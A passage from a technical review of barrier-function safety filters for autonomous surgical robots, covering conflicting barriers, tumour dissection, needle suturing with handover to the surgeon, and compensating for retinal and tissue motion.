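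The value 0.5 has no stated unit, and the distance mixes position with orientation. If positions are in metres, the region is very large for these tasks. One test path is a circle 0.75 m in circumference, so any two of its points are less than 25 cm apart. A much smaller d would make the model more trustworthy but could leave no allowed path around the obstacle. If every demonstration passes through the centre of a sphere of radius 40 mm, a tool that avoids the sphere must go at least 40 mm from the demonstrated path, into states that the demonstrations do not cover.

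The two barriers may also conflict. Without the margins and with no drift, standing still would satisfy both inequalities. With the margins, a tool at the surface of the forbidden region has to retreat at a speed of E₁ or more, and a tool at the edge of the task region has to move inwards at least as fast. Imagine the tool between the two, at distances c₁ from the vessel and c₂ from the edge, and let v be its speed away from the vessel. Leaving out the allowance for E₂, the inequalities are approximately

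v ≥ E₁ − γc₁ and −v ≥ E₁ − γc₂.

Adding the two conditions gives c₁ + c₂ ≥ 2E₁/γ. In the illustration, the passage must be at least 2.4 mm wide for the smaller error and 26 mm wide for the larger one. In a narrower passage, no velocity, however large, satisfies both conditions. Hu and colleagues do not prove that their program always has a solution. It has no input limits or slack variable, and they describe no fallback for when it is infeasible.

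### Cutting around a tumour

Endoscopic submucosal dissection removes an early tumour of the digestive tract in one piece through an endoscope. The surgeon injects fluid under the tumour, marks its edge, cuts around it and then separates it from the layer below. *Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation* (Kim, Iturrate and colleagues, 2025) applies a barrier filter to the marking and cutting steps. The filter also protects the tumour, because a cut into it would spoil the tissue for examination.

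Each tumour has a barrier h = D − r, where D is the distance from its centre to the tool and r is the radius to protect. The filter corrects the commanded velocity using the method of Molnar and colleagues, which requires the inner controller's tracking rate λ to exceed the barrier gain. Since the tumours stay still in this model, a velocity of zero satisfies all the barriers at once, so the barriers of neighbouring tumours do not conflict.

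The test was a MATLAB simulation of a three-joint arm. In each of three scenarios, one or two of the marks that define the cutting path lay inside a protected circle. One scenario had a single tumour. The other two had a pair of tumours close together, one to be removed and one to be preserved. The misplaced marks were on the tumour to be preserved in one of these scenarios and on the tumour to be removed in the other. The tool avoided the protected circles in all three scenarios, and higher gains let it pass closer to them.

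The three runs confirm that the method works when its assumptions hold. The simulation supplied exact tumour positions and left out the forces between tool and tissue. Kim and colleagues chose λ by trial, and their inner controller does not compensate for gravity or inertia. With such disturbances, the theorem guarantees only that the tool stays in a set somewhat larger than the safe one, and they do not calculate how much larger. In a real endoscope, cables move the joints, which have no room for sensors. Slack and friction in the cables make the tip's true velocity hard to measure, and the method depends on tracking that velocity. The barriers also do not limit how deep the tool cuts.

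### Suturing and the handover to the surgeon

In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) supplement the barrier filter with a detector for situations that the policy has not learned. They trained several diffusion policies to insert a needle, using about 100 simulated demonstrations, and validated them on 33 more. In familiar situations, the policies propose similar motions. When their proposals differ by more than a statistical threshold, the system is meant to return control to the surgeon.

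They tested the detector in a suturing simulator with a dropped needle (12 runs), a badly placed camera (8 runs), a suture pad that moved before the insertion (9 runs) and one that moved afterwards (27 runs). It responded late to the dropped needle. In the example they show, the needle fell at step 8 and the detector reacted at step 30. It did not always react when the pad moved before the insertion, because the new position often resembled one in the training data. The policy kept running after an alarm in all these tests, so they did not test the handover itself.

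Once the needle's tip enters an ellipsoid around the wound, the barrier in this study keeps it inside, so that the robot cannot pull the needle out and tear the tissue. Empleo and colleagues tested this only on a recorded path, because the simulator could not run a velocity controller faster than once per second. The corrected path stayed inside the ellipsoid. They do not expect the same speed limit on the real robot, because the da Vinci Research Kit accepts at least 100 commands per second.

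The paper's formula replaces the gradient of h with a unit vector, so near the surface of a sphere of radius a, a nominal gain of k acts like a true gain of 2k/a. The inner controller's tracking rate λ has to exceed this true gain, which means a smaller sphere needs faster tracking. With k = 10 mm/s and a = 5 mm, λ has to exceed 4 per second.

Empleo and colleagues also warn that the arm's calculated tip position is inaccurate, because its sensors sit at the motors and the cables between motor and joint have slack. Both error bounds in *SSP* compare successive readings from the same sensors, so a constant offset of 2 mm would leave them almost unchanged, even if it put the tool 2 mm closer to the vessel than the filter assumed.

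### Tissue that moves

Heartbeat and breathing move the tissue regardless of what the robot does. This motion is a virtual drift in the barrier inequality, as in the earlier example of the moving vessel. Marinho and colleagues handle moving objects by including the objects' velocity in the inequality, which requires tracking or estimating it.

In *Deep Learning-Enhanced Robotic Subretinal Injection with Real-Time Retinal Motion Compensation*, Wu, Esfandiari and colleagues (2025) do this for the retina without a barrier function. They cite a measurement of retinal motion along the needle's axis, with an amplitude of 81 µm at about one cycle per second. Breathing can move the retina by 0.1 to 0.3 mm from one extreme to the other. Their system images the eye four times a second, and a neural network predicts where the retina's surface will be 0.25 seconds later. The needle then moves towards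 its target depth at a speed proportional to the remaining distance, up to a limit.

In pig eyes on a moving stage, the network's largest prediction error ranged from 18 µm for the smallest and slowest motion to 137 µm for the largest and fastest. The largest tracking error was 43.5 µm with the needle above the retina. It rose to 200 µm inside the retina, because the needle shifts the layers and hides part of the image. A depth filter that kept the needle at least 200 µm from both layers would permit no position in a retina less than 400 µm thick.

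The insertions also used the gentlest motion, which has an amplitude of 50 µm at eight breaths per minute and a top speed of 0.04 mm/s. The motion of 81 µm at one cycle per second reaches 0.5 mm/s. *Towards Motion Compensation in Autonomous Robotic Subretinal Injections* (2024), which tracked the retina with the same type of scan, describes its method as a first step.

The robot can also move the anatomy. *CADeT* (2026) considers a robot that pulls on one organ, such as the stomach, to deform another behind it, such as the pancreas. The calculated h' is then wrong if the barrier treats the second organ as fixed. Suppose a tool is holding the tissue around a vessel, so that the vessel follows 80 per cent of the tool's motion. Retreating at 3 mm/s increases the distance at only 0.6 mm/s. If breathing pushes the vessel towards the tool faster than that, a tool with a speed limit of 3 mm/s cannot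 keep its distance. The tissue may also move closer to a second instrument nearby that is standing still.

Simulations with fixed spheres and cylinders test none of this. *Contact-Stable Deformable Tissue Simulation Using Implicit Integration and Live-Pose Grasp Constraints* (Oh, Yee and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator with deformable organs that a robot can grasp and lift. Friction alone held the tissue in none of 15 trials, while each method that attached the tissue to the gripper held it in 13 of 15. One of these methods attached the tissue at its original position, which made displaced tissue jump by up to 17.8 mm in a single step. A barrier filter cannot protect against such a jump. Attaching the tissue at its current position removed the jumps.

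### When stopping is not safe

Stopping is the natural backup for a velocity-controlled instrument near a fixed obstacle, but near moving tissue it may cause the injury it is meant to prevent. Suppose the retina moves back and forth once per second with an amplitude of 81 µm, and the robot stops its needle when the retina is farthest from the needle's base, with the tip 100 µm above the pigment epithelium. The retina then moves up to 162 µm towards the needle. If the tissue does not give way, the tip reaches the epithelium after 0.29 seconds.

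Withdrawing the needle is a better backup here, provided it starts in time. The robot has to withdraw at 0.5 mm/s or more to move faster than the retina. With images every 0.25 seconds, the retina can move 115 µm before the robot detects the movement, so the tip would have to stay at least that far above the epithelium throughout the injection. This distance is like a car's stopping distance, and a thin retina may not leave room for it. At nine images per second, the required distance falls to 55 µm.

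In suturing, withdrawing the needle can be dangerous because it may tear the wound. Holding the needle still is no safer if breathing moves the wound. If the safe ellipsoid were fixed in the room, the filter would hold the needle in the old place while the tissue moved away. Empleo and colleagues suggest using real-time computer vision to register the safe region to the tissue. The needle could then stay still relative to the wound until the surgeon takes over, but this backup is unavailable if the fault that triggered it is a lost camera image.
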